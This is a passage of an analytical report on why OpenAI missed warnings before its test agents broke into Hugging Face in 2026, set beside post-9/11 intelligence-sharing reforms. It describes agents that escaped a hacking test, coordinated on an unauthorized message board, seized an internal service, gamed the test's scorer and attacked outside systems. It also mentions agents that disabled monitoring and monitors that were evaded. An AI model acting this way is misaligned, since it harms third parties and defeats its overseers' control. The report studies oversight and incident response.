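The agents kept control for more than a week, and their traffic became so heavy that Artifactory failed late on July 4. The outage set off another alert, and on July 5 responders found an unauthorized account and other changes that revealed the administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. Yet OpenAI said the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for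 incident detection and response."

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight, and by the following afternoon they had a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI didn't notice anything suspicious until July 19.

### Two companies with halves of the same evidence

Hugging Face discovered the break-in independently and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had taken any of its data.

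On July 19, after agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own systems, a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory. Responders started shutting down ExploitGym about five and a half hours later. At that point they had no reason to connect the problem to Hugging Face.

The connection emerged on July 20. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face about them. The company had already replaced two of those credentials because of its own break-in. Its investigators had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same outside storage account, so the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

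Neither company had to reveal much to find this out. They compared some credentials, an address and an account name, none of which would help a competitor build a model. But they could do this only after OpenAI had found the credentials and thought to ask about them.

If the people who called Hugging Face on July 17 had known what OpenAI's agents did in May, OpenAI might have asked sooner whether the intruder was also one of its agents. On May 26, agents in an unrelated training run had used Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July break-in, but it would have been a good reason to ask. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew about those credentials before the later investigation.

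### Little sign that secrecy kept the warnings apart

OpenAI does not blame need-to-know rules for the failure. Its report doesn't describe anyone being refused information they had asked for, as Brian Jones was before the Iraq war. The responders on June 27 found the message board themselves. The leaders who didn't grasp its significance on July 5 ran incident response, so the information seems to have stalled on its way up within one part of the company.

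Secrecy may still have played a part. Only a small number of staff used the experimental model, so few people could notice how it tended to behave. OpenAI also had its "tenting" policy for sensitive projects. Before September 11, officials often withheld information that the rules allowed them to share, and a similar habit might have discouraged the team in May from telling the security staff. This is speculation, because OpenAI has not said whom that team told.

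### Specialists who saw different problems

OpenAI's own explanation is closest to specialization. The company concluded that unexpected agent behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can require several kinds of specialists.

The events of early July fit this explanation well. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so a security engineer might see an agent scanning a network as doing roughly what it was told. An alignment researcher would be more likely to worry that agents meant to work alone had organized themselves to cheat.

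The responders on July 5 treated the problem as a break-in and handled it well by that standard, closing the hole within about a day and reporting it to the manufacturer. But the agents had learned during training to look for such holes. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the experimental model, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as training went on and had sometimes earned rewards for it. Someone who knew this would not have expected one repair to hold for long, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have known it in early July, because the company learned it from reviews after the attack.

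The people who understood the test also knew of ExploitGym's estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to attack using the intended flaw. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolvable task would not alarm anyone by itself, since many tests contain mistakes. But knowing about these tasks would have helped the responders understand why the agents were so persistent and why they would probably try again after the repair.

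### The decisions to continue and to restart

Specialization is a weaker excuse for June 27, when the responders knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and had found a route into the wider network. They didn't need alignment expertise to see that the test was no longer working as intended. If agents can share answers, their scores are a poor measure of what each could do alone, so even someone who cared only about the results had a reason to stop the run.

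The decision to let the run continue may have looked more reasonable at the time. The responders had an alert about activity inside the research network, and agents in a hacking test were the obvious cause. If such tests set off dozens of harmless alerts every week, letting one more run continue would have been routine. OpenAI has not published how many harmless alerts these tests set off, and without that number Posner's warning about hindsight applies.

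The restart on July 7 is harder to excuse as a mistake that was clear only in hindsight. Two days earlier, responders had confirmed that agents taking this test had seized control of a shared service. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and then let more agents take the test. On July 6, agents had tried three times to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service and failed. Those attempts were in the logs, but it isn't clear that anyone looked at them before the restart.

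If one person had known about the sighting in May, the message board in June and the compromise in July, they would have known that the agents had already reached the internet, were cooperating, and could take over the service they all shared. It would then have been hard to justify restarting the tests before finding out why the agents behaved this way.

The three signs were much stronger than those in the hypothetical case of the model that underperforms on purpose, where each sign had an innocent explanation. Forbidden internet access should have prompted questions on its own. All three signs also involved the same service, so a shared incident log might have been enough to connect them, without anyone needing access to the whole company. If the team in May had made an entry, the responders in June could have found it by searching for "Artifactory".

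### What nobody was monitoring

OpenAI already had software that scanned agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it had used this mainly for agents that helped its staff write code, not for research tests. The agents on the message board often wrote openly about cheating, and some acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but nobody was reading what they wrote at the time.

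The alerts that did reach staff came from side effects of the agents' behavior, such as the network scan and the outage. The July 19 alert came from the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have learned of its involvement later, perhaps from Hugging Face.

OpenAI believes that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what to look for. In October, the company also reported that some agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

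On June 27, the security tool worked and responders correctly traced the alert to its source, but they let the run continue. Better monitoring might not have changed what happened.

No single explanation covers the whole period, and further facts could change the assessment of each stage:

| What happened | Best-supported explanation | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| The sighting around May 26 apparently led to no action | None yet | Whom the team told, and whether any rule discouraged it from telling others |
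| Staff let the run continue on June 27 | Poor judgment, perhaps because hacking seemed normal in a hacking test | How many similar alerts the responders were handling |
| OpenAI resumed testing on July 7 | Specialization, and a failure to pass the June finding upward | Whether those who approved the restart knew about the message board |
| OpenAI missed the attack from July 11 to 13 | Missing monitoring | Whether any alert reached staff who dismissed it |

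### What California alleges

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The state makes these claims on "information and belief" and has yet to prove them.

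Ignoring a warning sign differs from missing it because a person must understand the sign, at least roughly, to ignore it. The case for poor judgment will become much stronger if California proves that staff recognized the danger and broke a rule by continuing. If it proves only that the signs were in OpenAI's records, specialization or weak monitoring could still explain the failure.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI claims it learned of the loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says instead that its own alert on July 19 led it to contact Hugging Face. Some OpenAI staff had also known since May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. Part of the dispute may therefore be about whose knowledge counts as the company's.

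A separate lawsuit by a public interest law nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew before the attack that hundreds of agents were running out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's timeline supports the more limited claim that some employees knew about parts of the problem.

California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had shared information with the attorney general's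 office.

California's frontier AI law did little to bring the warnings together before the attack. San Francisco public broadcaster KQED reported that the law requires companies to report an incident to the state only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and that it excludes this kind of safety test. A duty to report escapes from test environments might have forced someone at OpenAI to collect the facts in May or June.

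The day before OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model. That model had also escaped a test environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. If the people who paused it had done so before July 7, they would have had another reason to question the restart.

### An investigation limited to the agents

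OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may misbehave, to investigate independently. The three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on August 26.

The review was narrow in scope. Its seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test contributed to their behavior. None covered what OpenAI's staff had known or done.

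| Limit | What it left out | What made it less serious |
|---|---|---|
| Dates from June 26 to July 13 | The sighting in May and the discovery of the attack | The period covered the whole attack on Hugging Face |
| Seven questions | Staff decisions, OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation | METR had earlier proposed close equivalents of six of them |
| Only data that OpenAI provided | Any activity that OpenAI's searches missed | The investigators traced a sample of messages and estimated that they had the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity |
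| No access to the main model | Experiments on how it would behave in other situations | OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers |
| At most 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning | The exact wording of some evidence | The investigators paraphrased other passages and marked them as paraphrases |

A critic could reasonably object that the limits OpenAI set kept its own conduct out of the investigation. The starting date excluded what the team saw in May, and the end date excluded everything from July 17 to July 20. The responses on June 27 and July 5 fell within the dates, but the investigation's questions did not cover them. As a result, the investigators could give a detailed account of what the agents knew but not of what OpenAI's staff knew.

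The questions also left out whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Ruberry reported in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organizations to unauthorized activity by early October. Investigating one attack could not have shown how common such behavior was.

The three people also received far more evidence than they could read. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text that averages a little less than a word). If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to finish them.

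The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the team sometimes took a while to notice. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They caught no deliberate lies but said they might have missed some.

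The investigators defended their work by saying that no team could have done a similar investigation in the same time without AI, and that OpenAI had been unusually forthcoming while its own inquiry was still under way. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and read the agents' reasoning without redactions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

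The two return visits are the best evidence for this defense. The original plan was for two days on site, and for the first two visits the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted the gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back and eventually gave them a much broader set of transcripts, covering nearly all the agents that had used the message board.

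The extra access let the investigators correct at least one significant misunderstanding. "PHASEONE" appeared often on the message board, and they first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned it was an agent's name, and that an agent using it had assigned work to hundreds of others. They could easily have left after two days with a mistaken picture of how the agents organized themselves.

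An independent review by Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were more interested in learning how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them, than in finding or stealing solutions to their tasks, which is how OpenAI describes their motives. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 seemed to be motivated mainly by tricking the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. These numbers are rough because an AI model classified the agents and the team did not check its classifications in detail.

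OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published version. In their redaction statement, the investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. One redaction they noted covered how OpenAI had trained and used the experimental model. Those details might have helped outsiders judge how closely the company guarded it.

The statement helps readers decide how far to trust the answers to the seven questions, but not what the investigators would have found by asking others. Wijk and colleagues also admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This worry affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

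After California sued OpenAI, a company spokesperson cited the independent report as evidence of OpenAI's openness, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI did give the investigators a great deal of material about its agents. But the report doesn't settle California's charge that the company ignored or missed warnings, because that question was outside its scope.

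Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators in conversation that the models had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. The researchers said this after the attack, so it does not show whether they had known in time to warn anyone.

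## Which government remedies joined information, and at what cost

After September 11, the United States spent two decades trying to join scattered warnings. The results are hard to judge because any plots the new arrangements stopped may still be secret, and agencies tend to count reports and meetings rather than results. This table shows, for each remedy, whether information reached new people, whether someone became responsible for following it up, and whether anyone then made a different decision. The entries are judgments based on the public record, which is weakest on decisions.

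| Remedy | Did information move? | Did someone become responsible? | Did decisions change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Counterterrorism Center | Yes | Partly, and more clearly after 2009 | Little public evidence |
| Director of National Intelligence | Probably | Yes, but with limited power over the agencies | Little public evidence |
| Joint Terrorism Task Forces | Yes, within each task force | Yes | Yes, in some cases |
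| Fusion centers run by states and cities | Yes, but much of it was useless | Rarely | A Senate inquiry could not confirm it |
| Information Sharing Environment, a set of common rules and standards | Yes | Until 2017 | No published measure |
| Joint duty, or postings to other agencies | Probably | No | No good evidence |
| Tear lines, the parts of secret reports written for passing on | Yes | No | No good evidence |
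| Rival assessors in Israel | Not their main purpose | Yes, for challenging the official view | Not enough to prevent the surprise in 2023 |

### A center and a director

The 9/11 Commission explained its design for the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) with a hypothetical case much like that of Mihdhar and Hazmi. The NSA learns that a suspected terrorist is traveling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. Analysts from several agencies, working together at the center, try to establish who he is and where he is going. The center then plans how to handle the case and assigns tasks to the CIA overseas, border officials and the FBI. Those agencies run the operations, while the center tracks their progress and updates the plan.

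Congress created the National Counterterrorism Center in a 2004 reform law. Its analysts could search databases from many agencies, but this access did not make anyone responsible for a particular lead, and the analysts failed to connect the reports they had before the Flight 253 attack. In 2010 the center addressed this gap by setting up a Pursuit Group to follow up fragmentary leads. Most public accounts of the group's work come from officials, so it is hard to tell how many threats it caught.

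The center's planning role has been weaker. The Commission wanted the center's head to have a say in choosing the counterterrorism chiefs at other agencies, because it feared the center would otherwise have "great nominal authority and little real power". Congress did not give the head that role, and the center's planners have depended heavily on other agencies' willingness to cooperate.

The 2004 law also created the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates what are now 18 intelligence organizations. Most of them belong to departments such as Defense, whose secretaries still command them. In 2009 the director, Dennis Blair, claimed the right to choose the top American intelligence representative in each foreign country, a role traditionally filled by the CIA's station chiefs. The CIA objected, and the White House sided with the CIA.

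The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), published for the 25th anniversary of the attacks, credits the reforms with significant changes in information sharing and coordination but also identifies remaining gaps. Better coordination is an achievement, but it does not by itself show that officials made better decisions about particular threats.

### Task forces that investigate

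Joint Terrorism Task Forces put FBI agents in the same office as local police and staff from other federal agencies. The first opened in New York in 1980, and by 2004 the FBI had them in 84 locations. A task force can open an investigation and assign someone to it, as well as share information.

The arrangement worked in September 2009, when investigators stopped Najibullah Zazi from bombing the New York subway. The case began with an intercepted email to an al-Qaeda contact, and task forces in Denver and New York pursued it. But sharing information nearly ruined the investigation. New York police intelligence officers asked one of their sources, an imam, about Zazi, and the imam warned him.

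Task forces have also missed people they had already examined. In 2011 Russia warned the FBI about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who lived near Boston. The Boston task force looked into him, found no link to terrorism and closed the inquiry. When Tsarnaev flew to Russia in January 2012, a customs officer on the task force received an alert. It is unclear whether the officer told the FBI agent who had handled the case, and nobody reopened it. In April 2013 Tsarnaev and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people.

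Boston's police commissioner told Congress that he had not known about the Russian warning about Tsarnaev, even though some of his officers worked on the task force. The FBI replied that those officers could have found the warning in a shared database. Both statements may be true, since someone who has never heard of Tsarnaev has no reason to search for him.

The two FBI offices that each left the investigation of Nidal Hasan to the other also worked through task forces. Task forces therefore seem to work best when one office handles a case from start to finish.

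### Fusion centers

States and major cities run fusion centers, which collect and analyze information about threats and share it with federal agencies. They were set up so that a local police officer's report could reach someone in Washington who knew why it mattered. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) funded the centers and sent its own officers to write reports from them.

In October 2012, after a two-year inquiry, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the centers had "not produced useful intelligence to support federal counterterrorism efforts", according to Government Executive (2012). DHS could say only that it had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion on them since 2003.

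The subcommittee examined 610 draft reports that DHS officers at the centers wrote over about 13 months. DHS canceled nearly a third of them before publication. Of the 386 unclassified reports it published, only 94 had any connection to terrorism, and more than a quarter of those seemed to duplicate the work of a faster FBI system. Security Magazine recounted that one center wrote up a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, so the program intruded on people's lawful activities as well as wasting money.

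The centers could also connect unrelated facts. In November 2011 the Illinois center reported that hackers in Russia had broken into a local water utility and destroyed a pump. The pump had burned out, and somebody had logged in from Russia five months earlier, but the login belonged to a contractor who was traveling there and had checked the system at the utility's request. Federal investigators found no evidence of an attack. A phone call to the contractor would have settled the matter, but nobody made one before the center sent out its report.

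DHS called the subcommittee's findings outdated and inaccurate, and said the subcommittee had ignored the benefits to local governments. Its parent, the full Senate Homeland Security Committee, also denounced the report and said that fusion centers had played a "significant role" in many recent terrorism cases (Dansky, 2012). DHS officials had credited the centers with helping to uncover the New York subway plot (*Anti-terror data centers criticized*, Los Angeles Times, 2012). The subcommittee examined this and similar cases but could not confirm that the centers had contributed as much as DHS claimed.

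DHS was right that the subcommittee focused on what reached the federal government. A center could be useful to a local police chief and still send federal agencies almost nothing of value. The findings are also 14 years old, but they remain the most detailed public evidence that a government can pay for a large increase in sharing and get mostly useless information.

### What GAO measured in 2017

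The Information Sharing Environment is a framework of policies, standards and technologies for sharing information about terrorism. It covers, for example, how to describe suspicious behavior in a report. If a police officer reports someone testing the locks at a dam, an analyst compares the behavior with an agreed list and judges whether it might be linked to terrorism before passing the report on.

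The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, keeps a High-Risk List of areas that badly need reform. It added terrorism-related information sharing in 2005 and announced its removal in February 2017, in *Progress on Many High-Risk Areas, While Substantial Efforts Needed on Others* (2017). The removal was an unusual mark of progress, since none of the other 31 areas on the list came off that year.

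GAO has five criteria for removing an area from its High-Risk List: committed leaders, enough people and money, a plan, a way to monitor it, and demonstrated progress. For information sharing, it also tracked nine action items. GAO's *Terrorism-Related Information Sharing* reports that agencies had completed all nine, which addressed the original concerns, but that "some risk" remained.

The decision is good evidence that agencies had built most of what they had promised and were tracking the rest. GAO did not test whether analysts had found plots sooner or whether officials had made different decisions. A review the following month by the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community, DHS and DOJ found that the agencies and their partners were committed to sharing, but that does not show that sharing worked either.

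When GAO made its decision, agencies had completed 13 of the 16 main objectives in the government's plan. The unfinished three matter a great deal for scattered warnings:

- **Data tagging:** Agencies had to label records in a standard way, so that one search could find related records in different systems.
- **Identity and access management:** They needed a shared way to confirm who a user was and what that person could open.
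- **Discovery and access:** They needed common rules that would let software decide whether a user could find and retrieve a record held by another agency.

Without these, an analyst who didn't already know where to look would still have trouble finding the missing part of a warning.

The program manager who oversaw the plan resigned in 2017, and the government did not appoint a successor. GAO's *Action Needed to Further Develop the Information Sharing Environment* (2023) found that agencies had since run several related projects, but nobody had checked how far these advanced the three objectives. Justice Department officials thought the intelligence director's office was responsible for checking. An official there said one of the offices working on the projects had not assessed this.

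Congress made the confusion worse in 2020 when it barred the president from delegating the program to the intelligence director but left the director responsible for appointing its manager. The framework still existed, but it had lost the one person responsible for making it work. Federal and local officials told GAO that the old manager had been able to settle disputes over access between DHS, the FBI and local partners.

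GAO finished its audit in November 2022 but could not issue its critical report until June 2023, because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence spent the months in between checking it for sensitive information.

### Postings and tear lines

The 9/11 Commission took the idea of joint duty from the military. A 1986 law had required officers to serve outside their own branch to win promotion, and the Commission believed this had changed the culture of the whole Defense Department. Under a similar program, intelligence staff generally need experience outside their home agency to reach senior positions. They learn what other agencies want to know and whom to call.

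The September 11 case gives mixed evidence about such postings. "Mary" was on assignment at the CIA when she recognized the importance of the cable about Hazmi's flight, but the CIA never sent the warning that another FBI officer posted there had drafted. A posted officer gains access and has a different point of view, but may not have the authority to send a message.

In 2012 GAO found that the joint duty program still needed a clearer strategy and training requirements. No public study appears to connect its postings to a threat that agencies caught or missed.

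Tear lines require fewer resources. An agency writes a second version of a secret report below a dividing line, leaving out whatever could expose the source. Above the line, the agency might write that a cook in a militant leader's house heard him order an attack on a hotel in Nairobi. Below it, the agency might write only that the leader's group plans to attack hotels in Nairobi. The hotel's guards can act on the second version without learning about the cook. Since 2012, a directive from the intelligence director has encouraged agencies to write tear lines for as wide a readership as possible.

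This kind of sanitized summary works well when the reader needs only the conclusion, but not when the reader has to judge whether it is true. Brian Jones's branch might have learned from a tear line that Iraq's production of chemical weapons had sped up, but its experts could not have judged that claim without details about the source.

Tear lines also don't change who is responsible for following up. A hundred people may receive a warning about hotels without any of them being assigned to find out which hotel. There are no good public figures on how often agencies write tear lines, or how often recipients ask for more detail or act on the warning.

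### Israel's opposite remedy

American reformers wanted to bring evidence and analysis together because the agencies had kept them apart. Israel drew nearly the opposite lesson from the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria took it by surprise. Military intelligence was then the only body that produced national assessments. Its analysts firmly believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could threaten Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.

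A commission led by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, investigated the failure. It criticized the country's dependence on a single assessor and recommended competing assessments from a research unit in the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, and a stronger one in the Foreign Ministry. Military intelligence also created a small devil's-advocate unit, whose experienced officers write papers arguing against the prevailing view. According to a 2007 account by Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of military intelligence research, these papers go directly to the head of military intelligence and the country's main decision-makers.

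The case of Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior officer, shows why that channel matters. In the days before the 1973 war, he wrote two papers warning that Egypt's military exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior did not forward them, so the analysts in charge of the national assessment never had to answer his argument.

Kuperwasser describes the unit as an insider and does not count how often it changed anyone's mind. In the clearest public test, in October 2023, Hamas surprised Israel again even though the unit and the rival assessors all existed. The Mossad works mainly abroad, so military intelligence and Shin Bet did most of the work on Gaza. Both misjudged Hamas, so the second assessor added little, as in the Flight 253 case. Shin Bet admitted its own failure in 2025.

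Rival offices can also give leaders a choice of answers. Before the 2003 Iraq war, a Pentagon policy office produced its own assessments of links between Iraq and al-Qaeda and presented them to senior officials. The assessments claimed a closer relationship than the intelligence agencies believed existed. The Pentagon's inspector general later called the office's actions inappropriate but not illegal.

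The two commissions disagreed most directly about duplication. The 9/11 Commission counted four overlapping centers for analyzing terrorism and argued that the government had too few experts to staff them all. It also conceded that centralization was both the NCTC's greatest virtue and its worst drawback, because a strong center might put too much power in one place. The Agranat Commission had examined a failure in which a single body was confident and wrong.

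Having one office gather the evidence and several others interpret it resolves part of the disagreement. But an error by the gathering office can still affect every assessor. Suppose it passes on 90% of the important reports, and each assessor recognizes the danger in 60% of the reports it receives. One assessor would catch 54% of the dangers, and three independent assessors would catch about 84%. Even a hundred could not catch more than 90%, because none of them would see the missing reports. Siman-Tov's papers were lost at this stage, so a rival assessor in Jerusalem would not have seen them either.

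### Cuts to the American center in 2025 and 2026

A central integrator is also easy to weaken, because a few decisions at the top can affect every agency that depends on it. The intelligence director's office had just under 2,000 employees when President Trump took office in January 2025 and about 1,500 by August, according to Defense One (2025). That month Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced further cuts that would bring the total reduction to more than 40%.

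Gabbard's plan folded three smaller centers, on foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats, into other parts of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). In a fact sheet, ODNI called the centers redundant because the National Intelligence Council already followed the same subjects. This resembles the 9/11 Commission's complaint about duplication, although ODNI also accused parts of the office of political bias.

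The NCTC survived, and 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* reported that its work would expand into drug trafficking and that Gabbard wanted it to exchange more information with state and local police. Drug and terrorism cases can overlap, but the expansion also gives analysts more to watch. The center's director, Joe Kent, then resigned in March 2026 over the war with Iran.

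The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (May 2026) proposed to limit the center's domestic activities. There are good civil liberties reasons to keep intelligence agencies out of domestic life, as the fusion centers' reports on lawful Muslim groups show. But the Commission had designed the center to work across the divide between foreign and domestic intelligence, where the government had lost track of Mihdhar and Hazmi.

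Gabbard stepped down in June, and her temporary replacement, Bill Pulte, cut faster. Within days he had dismissed six people and sent 45 others back to the agencies that had lent them, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026). A source told CBS that these people had no tasks or outdated ones. If so, losing them did little harm. But joint duty relies on staff on loan, and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* that the cuts had reached an important part of the office's coordinating work. By late July, Pulte was announcing a fifth round of dismissals.

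Jay Clayton, who took over in August, has partly changed course. He wants the office to return to traditional work such as coordinating the agencies, according to *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026). By November he was asking some of the staff on loan to come back, according to NBC News reporting relayed in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026). His requests suggest at least some of them had been doing useful work. No public evaluation has established whether the cuts caused anyone to miss a threat, and it may be years before one can.

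Later in November, Clayton also became acting national cyber director, according to *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026). Until the Senate confirms someone else for that job, the official who coordinates the intelligence agencies will run a second office.

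## How an AI company can keep secrets and still see the whole

The chief executive of an AI company can order changes to who can read what, whereas the American intelligence director often had to persuade other departments to make them. A company therefore has a wider choice of arrangements, which differ mainly in how much secret material has to leave its compartment.

### Sharing flags, files, summaries or an argument

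A shared register of flags would reveal the least. Anyone who saw something odd would enter the date, the model involved and the kind of evidence, such as a security log or a test score, but none of the underlying material. Software would trigger an investigation when two separate kinds of evidence pointed to the same model, much as the two-flag rule does. In the hypothetical case of the model that underperforms on purpose, four entries about one unreleased model would have justified renaming the test files and rerunning the biology test.

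Such a register could fail if the security team and the biology testers used different codenames for the same model, because software couldn't match their entries. The company could give each model a random number that only the software can match to its codenames. A thief who copied the register would then learn how many models the company had and which ones caused trouble, but not how it trained them. The bigger weakness is that the register would still depend on staff reporting things they normally ignore.

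A small team with access to every compartment could find connections that nobody had thought to report, but each member could also leak everything. Anthropic plans to give much of this work to software. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the goal of an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behavior by staff or models, and training that departs from the company's published principles for its models.

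Fewer people would need to read the secrets, but the logs would be an attractive target, and the AI searching them might share the faults it was looking for. Existing monitors can also be evaded. A METR researcher who played a misbehaving model inside Anthropic got past some of them with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026).

As a compromise, teams could send sanitized summaries to a central reviewer, who could notice that two teams' conclusions conflict without learning the methods behind them. But, as with tear lines, the reviewer can't tell whether a summary is accurate. Spot checks against the original files would help. If 5% of summaries left out something important, a reviewer who checked 30 random ones would have about a 79% chance of finding at least one such omission.

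A safety case is a single written argument that brings together all the evidence on whether a system is safe enough. If one person owns it, that person has to make the parts fit together. The owner would probably have noticed, for example, that a company had chosen ordinary protection for its model weights because it relied on filters, even though a thief could run the stolen model without them.

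Anthropic's Risk Reports come close to this. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report explaining how its models' abilities, the possible threats and its safeguards fit together. Internal experts write the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve it together. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version, so many people can object if it contradicts what they know.

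However, people who write a safety case are usually trying to support a conclusion, so they may leave out an odd fact that doesn't fit. A periodic report can also come too late. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The lapse lasted longer than the maximum interval between Risk Reports, although the public did learn of it from a Risk Report.

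| Arrangement | Who sees what | What could leak | Blind spot it removes | Use at AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled flags | Software sees short entries, and investigators open files only for flagged cases | Which models cause trouble, and how often | Weak signs in different compartments, if staff report them | None known |
| Team read in everywhere | A few people can open every file | Everything | Connections that nobody thought to report | None known, though Anthropic plans central logs that AI would search |
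| Sanitized summaries | A central reviewer reads each team's conclusions | The conclusions, but few of the methods | Conflicts between teams' conclusions | Partly, in the reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives |
| Safety case with one owner | The owner examines the evidence for every claim | Much of the safety evidence | Conflicting assumptions and unsupported claims | Nearly, in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which two executives approve |

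### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Connecting the signs is useful only if someone then acts on them. In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it plans to decide in advance who acts when a model misbehaves. It is listing the behaviors that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. Its examples are attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security.

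OpenAI also plans to specify which alignment, safety, security and other specialist teams must join the response. It will decide who may pause or end the work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

The most concrete part of the plan is a 30-minute limit for ruling out the most serious alerts from the software that monitors agents' reasoning. These alerts page staff at any hour, and if the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish in that time that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Staff therefore need a good reason to continue, whereas on June 27 the responders let the ExploitGym run go on because they saw no need to stop it.

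By June 27 they had confirmed that supposedly isolated agents were using a message board, so they could hardly have called the alert false. But it isn't clear that the new rule would have covered the alert, because OpenAI describes the rule as part of its monitoring of agents' reasoning, and the June alert came from a tool that detected a network scan.

The rest of the plan would probably have helped at other stages. The team that saw the message board in May would have had to escalate it, because unauthorized coordination is on the list. Someone with a defined right to approve restarts would have had to decide whether to resume testing on July 7.

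OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something, so nearly an hour could pass before anyone stops the work. On July 11, agents took only 29 minutes to go from uploading a file designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their secrets to posting working Hugging Face credentials on the message board. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page. It also expects that its current monitoring would have given a day's warning, in which case an hour's delay would have mattered much less.

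The rule could also cause so many interruptions that staff find ways to avoid it. If the monitors sent ten serious alerts a week and responders couldn't resolve two of them in time, two projects would stop every week. The easiest way to prevent this would be to classify fewer alerts as serious. The people who set the severity levels will therefore have much of the power over when work stops, and OpenAI was still developing those levels in August.

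Secrecy could also use up the half hour, because a responder paged at 3 a.m. about an experimental model may not have permission to read its logs. OpenAI could avoid this by giving the named responders permission in advance, but its plan doesn't mention this.

### What METR read at Anthropic

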